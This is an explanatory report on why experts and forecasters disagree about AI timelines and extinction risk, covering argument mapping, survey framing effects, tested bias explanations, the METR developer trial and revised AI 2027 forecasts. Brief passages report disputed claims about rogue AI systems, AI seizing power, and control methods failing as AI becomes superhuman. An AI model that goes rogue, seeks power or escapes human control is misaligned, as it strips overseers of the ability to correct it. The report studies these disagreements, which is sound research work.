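Language models did most of the work. They summarised what each guest said about AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the claims supporting them, including claims the guest had left unstated. Optimistic conclusions about existential risk were then paired with pessimistic ones, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 7,526 of these pairs.

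The models identified the claims on which the two guests in each pair differed, and classified a difference as a root if it didn't depend on any of the others. The table shows how the root disagreements about existential risk divided among five types, with an example claim of each type from the podcast.

| Type of claim | Example | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | If some AI systems go rogue, good ones can stop them | 40.1% |
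| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | about 4% |

The first three examples come from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who dismisses the danger. The models compared one of his arguments with one by Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI for ever, and found seven differences. Four of them depended on whether AI will improve gradually. For example, LeCun thinks engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving the design over decades. This requires AI to improve slowly enough for them to keep up. The other differences depended on whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the history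 of countermeasures is a guide to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

The results suggest that people who argue about extinction disagree mostly about how the world works and much less about what is good. That is encouraging, because people can investigate whether one thing causes another. But there are several reasons not to rely on the exact percentages.

Two models did each step separately and a third made the final decision. For existential risk, the first two models had both found a given difference in the final list 74% of the time, and had traced it to exactly the same claims 60% of the time. When they found the same difference, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had extracted 200 of the arguments correctly from the summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. Nobody did a similar check on whether the models had found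 the real disagreements or put them in the right category.

Models can also give the same answer because they make the same mistake. Truong and colleagues mention an earlier study in which language models identified the sources of conflicts almost as well as people did, but attributed too many to causal beliefs. Causal claims are the largest category here, so some of the 40% may come from the same error.

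Disagreements about what counts as good evidence were important in the 2023 collaboration, but the scheme has no separate category for them. Marc Andreessen, who supplied the last two examples in the table, objected on the podcast that predictions of extinction can't be tested. His objection is partly a definition of science and partly a standard of proof, so the scheme splits it between two categories.

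Finally, the method shows how people argue but can't show why they believe their conclusions. Someone who wants to believe that AI is safe may still argue from facts and causes, as Kunda's account predicts, so the small share of evaluative disagreements doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. The method does give critics something more useful to discuss than motives, because the truth of LeCun's claim about rogue AIs doesn't depend on what he wants to believe.

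### What divides "AI 2027" from "AI as Normal Technology"?

Two of the most widely read AI forecasts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes how AI could begin to automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

That July, some of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk Magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. Both sides consider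 alignment unsolved and would not let current AI systems control anything critical.

They even agreed about what would happen if "strong AGI" arrived within ten years. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world would not be normal at all if it arrived that soon, but they doubt it will. When the statement appeared, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

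Much of this gap comes from an assumption about how fast AI can improve. *AI 2027* predicts that once AI can do AI research, it will improve itself so fast that it overcomes most other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve however clever it is. This disagreement affects their timelines. A second disagreement, about control, affects their estimates of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that other methods of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

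Because of these assumptions, the same news can matter much more to one side than to the other. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, more people became interested in the idea that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might have misunderstood the idea. The two expect slow change even if AI keeps improving quickly, because companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and institutions must adapt. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. They therefore say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view.

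Like the forecaster who thought benchmark jumps meant nothing, Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to change their minds when they see something they would expect whether or not they were right, so a critic would be wrong to call it denial when they don't. Nor have they failed to imagine exponential growth in AI's abilities, since their argument allows for it. But if no new model can count against their theory, it needs to be testable in some other way. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, and they want to measure when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work.

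The two sides also disagree about which questions divide them. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, considers AI self-improvement a crux and was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about it because they think the obstacles lie outside the AI.

In another exchange, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools and training as part of human ability, so they don't think the brain's limits settle the question. The two sides were partly using "human ability" to mean different things, which each could easily have mistaken for obtuseness in the other.

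Both sides may still have chosen their assumptions for bad reasons, and readers can't tell that from a joint statement. Both sides could also be making the same mistake where they agree.

### How much of the gap comes from the question?

Two people who give different numbers may have answered different questions. Grace and her colleagues tested this by randomly giving researchers different versions of the questions in the AI Impacts survey. Some estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Other versions asked about occupations instead of tasks, or changed the question about extinction.

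| Subject | Version of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of AI beating people at every task | Give a date for each probability | 17 years |
| | Give a probability for each date | 34 years |
| Year with a 50% chance of AI beating people at everything | Every task | 2047 |
| | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Median chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Caused by future AI advances | 5% |
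| | Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% |
| | Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |

Researchers asked for probabilities at fixed dates put the 50% point twice as far away as those asked for dates. The versions were assigned at random, so the two groups' opinions should have been about the same. The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. The 50% date is 2047 for AI doing every task better than people and 2116 for AI doing every occupation, so a concerned writer and a sceptical one can correctly quote dates 69 years apart from the same survey. An occupation is arguably just a set of tasks, so an AI that could do every task better should be able to do every job. But the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and thinking about those may have made people more cautious. Grace and colleagues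 don't know what explains the gap.

The answers about extinction aren't consistent either. The last event in the table, in which people lose control of an advanced AI and it kills everyone, is one way that an AI advance could cause human extinction, so it can't be more likely than the first event. Yet its median was twice as high. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, which exaggerates the difference between the medians, but the average was also higher for the last question (19.4%) than for the first (16.2%). Perhaps mentioning a loss of control made extinction easier to imagine.

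The public's answers can change far more depending on how the question is asked. In a survey linked to the 2022 tournament, the median member of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the organisers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to less than one in ten million. Grace and colleagues mention a similar result for AI, in which college graduates' answers changed by a factor of nearly a million.

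The organisers changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the examples and how much from the odds. People may find it hard to express a tiny chance as a percentage, and 1% can feel like the smallest possible answer. They may also choose a number close to the examples. Either way, most of them probably had no definite probability in mind before they answered.

These effects are far bigger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters, but they can't explain it directly, because both groups answered the same question. They could explain it if the format affects one group more, perhaps because superforecasters are more used to giving probabilities well below 1%. The organisers could test this by asking both groups again and randomly choosing who answers in odds. If the gap were much smaller among those who answered in odds, part of it would come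 from how people turn a vague impression into a number.

Comparisons between surveys are even less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median risk estimate of 70% among 89 people after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was about the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody will restrain AI development, a 70% risk if nobody does and a 3% risk if somebody does. They would answer 70% to this survey's question, but about 20% if asked for the overall risk.

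### What does a single probability leave out?

Some sceptics won't give a p(doom) because they think nobody knows enough to choose a number. They object that a figure like 10% looks the same whether it comes from long experience or from a guess. As a result, lists of well-known people's estimates leave out some of those who think such estimates are worthless.

Suppose Priya and Sam both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Priya thinks the outcome depends on countless chance events, and that about one in ten worlds like ours would end badly. Sam thinks catastrophe is certain if a particular theory is true and impossible if it is false, and gives the theory a 10% chance of being true. They then see an experimental result that is four times as likely if Sam's theory is true than if it is false. Sam's estimate rises to 31%, but Priya's stays at 10% because she doesn't think the result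 has any bearing on the chance events. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their original answers, and an observer might wrongly conclude that Priya was ignoring the evidence.

People can also turn the same uncertainty into different numbers. Suppose two forecasters each think the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. One takes the average and reports about 10%. The other reports 1.4%, because it is about 14 times the lower figure and a fourteenth of the higher one. The first is correct, because an even chance that the figure is 20% already contributes 10 percentage points to the average. But someone who saw only the two answers would put these forecasters on opposite sides of the debate, although they believe the same things.

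The AI Impacts survey shows that a single estimate can leave out much of what a person expects from AI. Among the researchers who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Overall, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Many of these people could sound hopeful or alarmed, depending on which answer a reporter quoted.

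Probabilities are still useful. A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to judge whether the danger is large enough to act on, even if no official writes down a number. Without numbers, nobody could have found out that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a good way to check many predictions about AI, so they would rather put more effort into measuring what AI is doing now. When nobody can check a forecast for decades, it helps to ask the forecaster for a range and for what evidence would change it. Priya and Sam would have named different evidence from the start.

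## Which specific bias explanations have been tested?

Bias could account for part of the disagreement about AI, since differences in knowledge, assumptions and wording may not explain all of it. Showing that a particular bias contributes requires evidence that people have it, that one side has more of it than the other, and that its effect is large enough to matter.

Suppose films double everyone's estimate of the danger. A sceptic who would otherwise have said 0.1% says 0.2%, and a concerned forecaster who would otherwise have said 10% says 20%. Both are biased, but the concerned forecaster's estimate is 100 times the sceptic's with or without the films. If films affected only the concerned forecaster, the ratio would rise from 100 to 200, and most of the disagreement would still need another explanation.

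### Do people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them?

Some critics think that people who expect advanced AI soon are hoping it will save them from death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, expressed this suspicion as the "Maes–Garreau law", named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. The law is that people tend to predict an exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives.

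AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Maes, who looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted when people would copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date roughly matched the year the predictor would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data. When Kelly did his own small search, he found only that many people expected the technology within their lifetimes.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. For 55 of the timelines, the researchers could also estimate when the predictor would die.

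Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is not much more than the about nine that would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it.

AI Impacts used a different test on a later version of the database. If people time their predictions to their own deaths, older people should expect AI sooner. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in 50 years, and a 70-year-old would predict it in ten. The correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, practically zero.

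A weaker version of the charge is that people choose dates within their lifetimes, though not necessarily at the end of them. This is hard to test, because anyone under 50 who honestly expects AI in 20 years will expect to live to see it.

These results count against only one kind of wishful thinking. Human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying, so the law might still hold for predictions about copying minds. The database also mixes people who looked forward to AI with people who feared it. Those who feared it might prefer a date after their own death, so the two groups' wishes could cancel out.

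AI Impacts suggests a more direct test, checking whether people who think AI will be good for the world also expect it sooner. The survey by Grace and colleagues allows a rough comparison between regions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. They also gave a median 15% chance to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among researchers from North America. Both results fit wishful thinking, but wishful thinking alone would not explain why the same group, when asked directly about human extinction, gave it a median 10% chance, twice the median among researchers from Europe or North America.

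### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range is convenient for a researcher because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. In the database, 34 of the 95 timelines were 16 to 25 years long.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls this "moving horizon" bias and warns that the evidence comes from a limited dataset. The pattern can also arise without bias or excuses. Suppose someone thinks that AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Whether asked in 1970 or 2010, they would give it a 50% chance of arriving within about 20 years, though their 3.4% estimate could be wrong.

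In more recent surveys, the predicted wait for advanced AI has not stayed fixed. In 2016, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. That estimate fell to 38 years in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last figure is close to the traditional 20 years, but a constant preference for a safely distant date wouldn't explain why the estimate fell so much.

### Do enthusiasts enter the field and forecast early dates?

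People who think AI will advance quickly have more reason to work on it. Researchers may therefore give early dates because of the optimism that brought them into the field rather than anything they have learned there. If so, people working directly on AGI should give the earliest dates, other AI researchers later ones, and everyone else the latest.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions was based on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the column recorded how a person had reached a prediction, such as by using a model or by relying on expert opinion. Armstrong and Sotala had taken it to record whether the person was an expert, so several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. They agreed that this was a mistake. It doesn't affect their test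 of the Maes–Garreau law or the total of 34 timelines, which didn't depend on who was an expert.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* grouped predictors by occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. Self-selection would produce a similar order.

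The samples were tiny, however. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 predictions from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and others. When Armstrong reanalysed the four groups for Katja Grace, half of the predictions from the "others" group were for dates more than 75 years away. Moving one or two of them could shift that group's median by decades.

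A difference between groups doesn't show that the group with earlier forecasts is biased. AGI researchers may have predicted earlier dates because they knew more about AGI. AI Impacts thinks self-selection probably made researchers' dates too early by decades, but accepts that it can't rule out expertise as the cause. AGI researchers' dates were roughly two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, and AI Impacts treats this gap as the most that self-selection is likely to have contributed to their disagreement.

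Comparing people by how long they have worked on AI can help separate the two explanations. If knowledge led them to expect AI sooner, those with more experience might give earlier dates. Self-selection happens before people join the field, so it doesn't predict this trend. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates researchers gave, which fits self-selection slightly better. But everyone in their survey had already published at a leading venue, so even the newcomers knew a lot about AI.

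Evidence from 2025, however, suggests that enthusiasm for AI doesn't strongly affect forecasts. If it did, computer scientists and people in the industry should expect faster progress than economists and policy specialists, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences among these four groups on its expert panel. Arvind Narayanan, who expects slow change, co-wrote the panel's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), so AI enthusiasts didn't produce this result on their own. But economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month may be unusually interested in it too.

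Enthusiasts might also be more willing to answer surveys, and only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. To limit this problem, Grace's team kept the invitation vague about the survey's subject and paid people to participate. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its effects on society, so most probably had no long-standing cause to promote.

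AI experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, as the tournament and later surveys showed. So even if optimists are more likely to enter the field, their optimism hasn't made their recent forecasts too early. Self-selection could still have made those forecasts less wrong than they would otherwise have been, but that would be no reason to move the experts' dates later.

### Does money shape AI forecasts?

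People who attribute AI forecasts to financial incentives make different predictions about AI company employees, depending on how they think the companies profit. Employees should expect advanced AI sooner than outsiders do if their companies benefit from hype, and should think AI is less dangerous than outsiders do if their companies benefit from reassuring the public.

Grace and colleagues compared researchers in industry with researchers in universities. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the long-run effects of human-level AI, giving a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

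Equal medians can hide a small difference, because people prefer round numbers. If a typical academic thought the risk was 6% and a typical industry researcher thought it was 4%, both might answer 5%. Rounding could hide an effect of a percentage point or two, but not one large enough to explain the gap between forecasters who say 0.1% and those who say 20%.

People in different occupations on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave similar forecasts, but the leaders of the most advanced AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert. A financial motive could explain this difference, but the leaders had also seen unreleased models, and their forecasts did well when Benjamin Todd compared them with results.

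In 2022, superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI, expected slower progress than the experts did, as the hype explanation predicts. But by spring 2026, they were giving slightly earlier dates for AGI than the experts were. So people can expect AGI early without profiting from AI.

We can't learn much about Jensen Huang or Dario Amodei from any of these comparisons. The "industry" group includes people whose employers would be barely affected if AI fell short of expectations, and a salary is a much smaller incentive than a large share in a company. Some academics also have a stake, because they receive money from AI companies or hope to work for one.

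The comparisons also don't test the equivalent charge against the concerned side, that people exaggerate the danger because they earn a living from preventing it. To test this, researchers would need to compare people paid to work on AI safety with people who know as much about it but have other jobs. They would also have to account for worried people being more likely to take safety jobs.

In medicine, researchers can measure the influence of money because several teams often test the same drug, some with funding from its manufacturer and some without. Reviewers who compare the results have generally found that company-funded studies reach conclusions favourable to the company more often. Reviewers can also look for the cause, for example by checking whether a company compared its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

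This is good evidence that financial interests can affect research by trained scientists, and a reason to take the charge seriously in AI. But we can't assume the effect is the same size in AI forecasting, because a drug company can influence how scientists design a trial and whether they publish it, and forecasting a date for AGI doesn't involve a trial.

Researchers could come closer to the medical comparison by asking company employees, academics and independent forecasters to predict the same short-term benchmark results, then checking whether the employees' errors more often favored their employers. They could go further by following members of a monthly panel who join or leave AI companies. If someone's timeline shortened soon after they received shares in a company, money would be a plausible cause, though so would access to the company's unreleased models.

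### Do people misjudge how much AI helps them?

The best-designed test of any of these explanations is a randomised trial of programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. They expected some speedup because most earlier studies had found one.

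The 16 developers in the study had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

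Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even if AI slowed them by only 2%, they were badly wrong to believe it had saved them 20% of their time.

The developers could generally tell which tasks would be long. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. They never did the same task with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison that could have corrected this error.

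Becker and colleagues watched recordings of the developers' screens to see how they spent their time. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own projects, and the projects' size. The researchers stress that AI might well speed up people who work on small or unfamiliar projects.

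Outsiders made a similar mistake. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists, who predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and to 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%. Their error is weaker evidence of bias than that of the developers, who misjudged work they had done themselves. Earlier experiments, with simpler tasks, had found that AI saved programmers between 21% and 56% of their time, so the outsiders may have made a reasonable guess from unrepresentative studies.

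METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analyzed the data separately and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

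METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. Using AI for all ten would save two hours, or 20%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI wouldn't speed up, the researchers will find no speedup. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that developers were likely getting more benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

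People may still have been overestimating the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Seven people reported that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

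METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the error it had revealed. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If it is right, people can reduce a bias in their own judgement when they have a measurement of it, whereas being told about a bias in general usually helps less.

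The trial shows that a group of skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own work. This is relevant to some AI forecasts, such as predictions that AI will arrive soon because it already speeds up AI research. Suppose the remaining research would take 12 years at the old pace. Researchers who believe AI triples their speed would expect to finish in four years, but if it raises their speed by only half, they would need eight, twice as long as they expected.

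Researchers disagree about how much AI coding agents have increased output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that the agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this estimate. It doesn't rely on how productive people feel, but it does depend on whether the extra code was worth writing.

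METR didn't compare concerned developers with sceptical ones, so the trial can't show that either side is more prone to this error. The bias also doesn't extend to everything about AI, since machine-learning experts overestimated how much AI would help these developers, but AI experts in other studies underestimated how quickly it would improve on benchmarks. Sceptics who still cite the 2025 slowdown as evidence that AI is useless to programmers are relying on a test of older models, which later ones have far surpassed.

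### Do people underrate exponential growth?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In experiments, people who see the first few numbers of a rapidly growing series usually guess much too low when asked for a later one. To explain disagreement about AI forecasts, this bias would also have to be stronger in people who expect slow progress.

METR's survey shows what such a bias might look like. Respondents' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. That forecast is lower than the 2.7 they would have reached if the multiplier had kept rising by the same amount each year, and lower still than the roughly 3.1 they would have reached if it had kept rising by the same proportion.

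But the forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. The respondents may have expected the gains to slow down, perhaps because people still have to check AI's work. They may also have preferred a round number. Nobody will know whether they were too cautious until March 2027, and even if the forecast proves too low, the cause could be missing information about new models rather than bias.

Most AI researchers can at least imagine very rapid growth. Grace and colleagues asked about an argument that AI, after taking over most research and development, could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability of such an explosion in progress was 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within 30 years. People who give these answers are uncertain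 about accelerating progress, not unaware of the possibility.

The bias also does not fit the 2022 tournament's forecasts of carbon capture, which were far too high, or Narayanan's long timeline, which allows for rapid growth in AI's abilities.

In a proper test, researchers would give people with short and long timelines some growth problems unrelated to AI, such as the size of a debt or the spread of a plant across a pond. If the people with long timelines did worse, researchers could teach half of them to solve such problems and see whether their timelines became shorter than the other half's. Without the second step, the difference in scores might be due to mathematical training, which could affect forecasts in other ways.

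### Do fear, personality or science fiction make people worried about AI?

If fear explains the disagreement, anxious people should give higher estimates of the danger. If science fiction explains it, higher estimates should come from people who have seen more films about dangerous machines, or who have such a film in mind when they answer. Neither the AI Impacts survey nor the 2023 collaboration measured participants' anxiety or recorded which films they had watched, so they provide only indirect evidence.

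Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction a somewhat higher probability when the question mentioned losing control of AI, a common film plot. This fits the availability explanation, but the medians differed only by a factor of two, far less than the gap between the two sides in the 2023 collaboration.

The short warnings in Severin Field's experiment had no clear effect on people's opinions, though years of films might have a larger one.

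Machines seizing power doesn't seem to be AI researchers' main worry, though we might also expect it to be if their worries came from films. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of AI researchers said that false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses, and 73% of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Of 11 traits that the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043, the researchers rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely. But these answers describe AI researchers in general, and the minority who are very worried about extinction may think differently.

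A related explanation is that people fear the unfamiliar, in which case they should worry less as they get to know AI. A 2023 poll of American voters gives this some support. According to Grace and colleagues, the third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who hadn't. But AI researchers, who know it far better than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The difference among voters could also arise because people who are less worried about AI are more willing to try it.

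Personality could affect both sides, since anxious people might exaggerate a danger and people who hate uncertainty might avoid thinking about it. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Either a general tendency to worry or a general belief that civilisation is fragile would produce this pattern. To tell these apart, researchers could give forecasters a standard anxiety test and ask them about ordinary dangers with known frequencies, such as house fires. If the forecasters concerned about AI were accurate about house fires, temperament would be a less likely explanation for their AI estimates.

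The table sets out what the evidence shows about each explanation.

| Explanation | Do people have this bias? | Is it stronger on one side? | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect AI near the end of their own lives | Little sign of it in past predictions | Not compared | Very unlikely |
| Enthusiasts enter the field and forecast early dates | Plausible, but hard to separate from expertise | AGI researchers gave earlier dates, but occupations on the 2025 panel didn't differ systematically | Perhaps part of the gap in older timelines |
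| Money shapes forecasts | Yes in medicine, uncertain in AI | Industry and academia give similar answers, while company leaders expect faster progress | Not among ordinary researchers, unknown for company leaders |
| People overrate how much AI helps them | Yes, among experienced developers in early 2025 | Not compared | Could shorten some timelines, but doesn't bear directly on extinction |
| People underrate exponential growth | Yes in the laboratory | Not measured in the AI surveys discussed here | Unknown, but not for those who expect fast progress and slow adoption |
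| Fear, personality or science fiction causes concern | Vivid wording may raise estimates | Not measured in the AI surveys discussed here | The measured effect of wording is far too small, and the rest is unknown |

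## Do forecasters change their minds when evidence arrives?

Most of the surveys discussed so far recorded what people believed at one time. Tracking the same forecasters as new evidence arrives is another way to test why they disagree, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of change. If bias alone kept forecasts from changing, strong evidence should hardly affect them, or should affect them only when it was welcome. If people disagree because they have different priors and different models of how AI will develop, they should change their minds on the questions the evidence addresses and continue to disagree on the rest. Noise would make their forecasts change at random.

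### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its timelines several times. Its original scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been only the single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

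| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 from three of the authors |
| December 2025 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
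| August 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human AI researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so we can't compare every row directly. But the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the same coding milestone as the December forecast, and Eli Lifland's date moved earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's. A reader commented on the update that the authors' dates now lay between their original ones and those from the end of 2025. So their timelines lengthened during 2025 and then began to shorten.

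Events in 2025 gave Lifland and Kokotajlo good reason to choose later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted for that year. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Unless AI sped up the research, they expected it to come later still, because growth in computing power and staff would slow. They reported 65% even though averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category gave a more flattering 75%, because they thought that average was a worse measure. By July 2026, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75%.

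In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that their main method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

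The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on an index that combines many tests, up from 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's help with research now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

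Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimated a speedup of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much, and named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the new forecast. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

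Forecasters should lose confidence in a model when something happens that was very unlikely under it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model under which the speedup had a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival model under which it had a 50% chance. After learning of the speedup, the forecaster should be only 42% confident in the first model, so a single report can justify a large revision.

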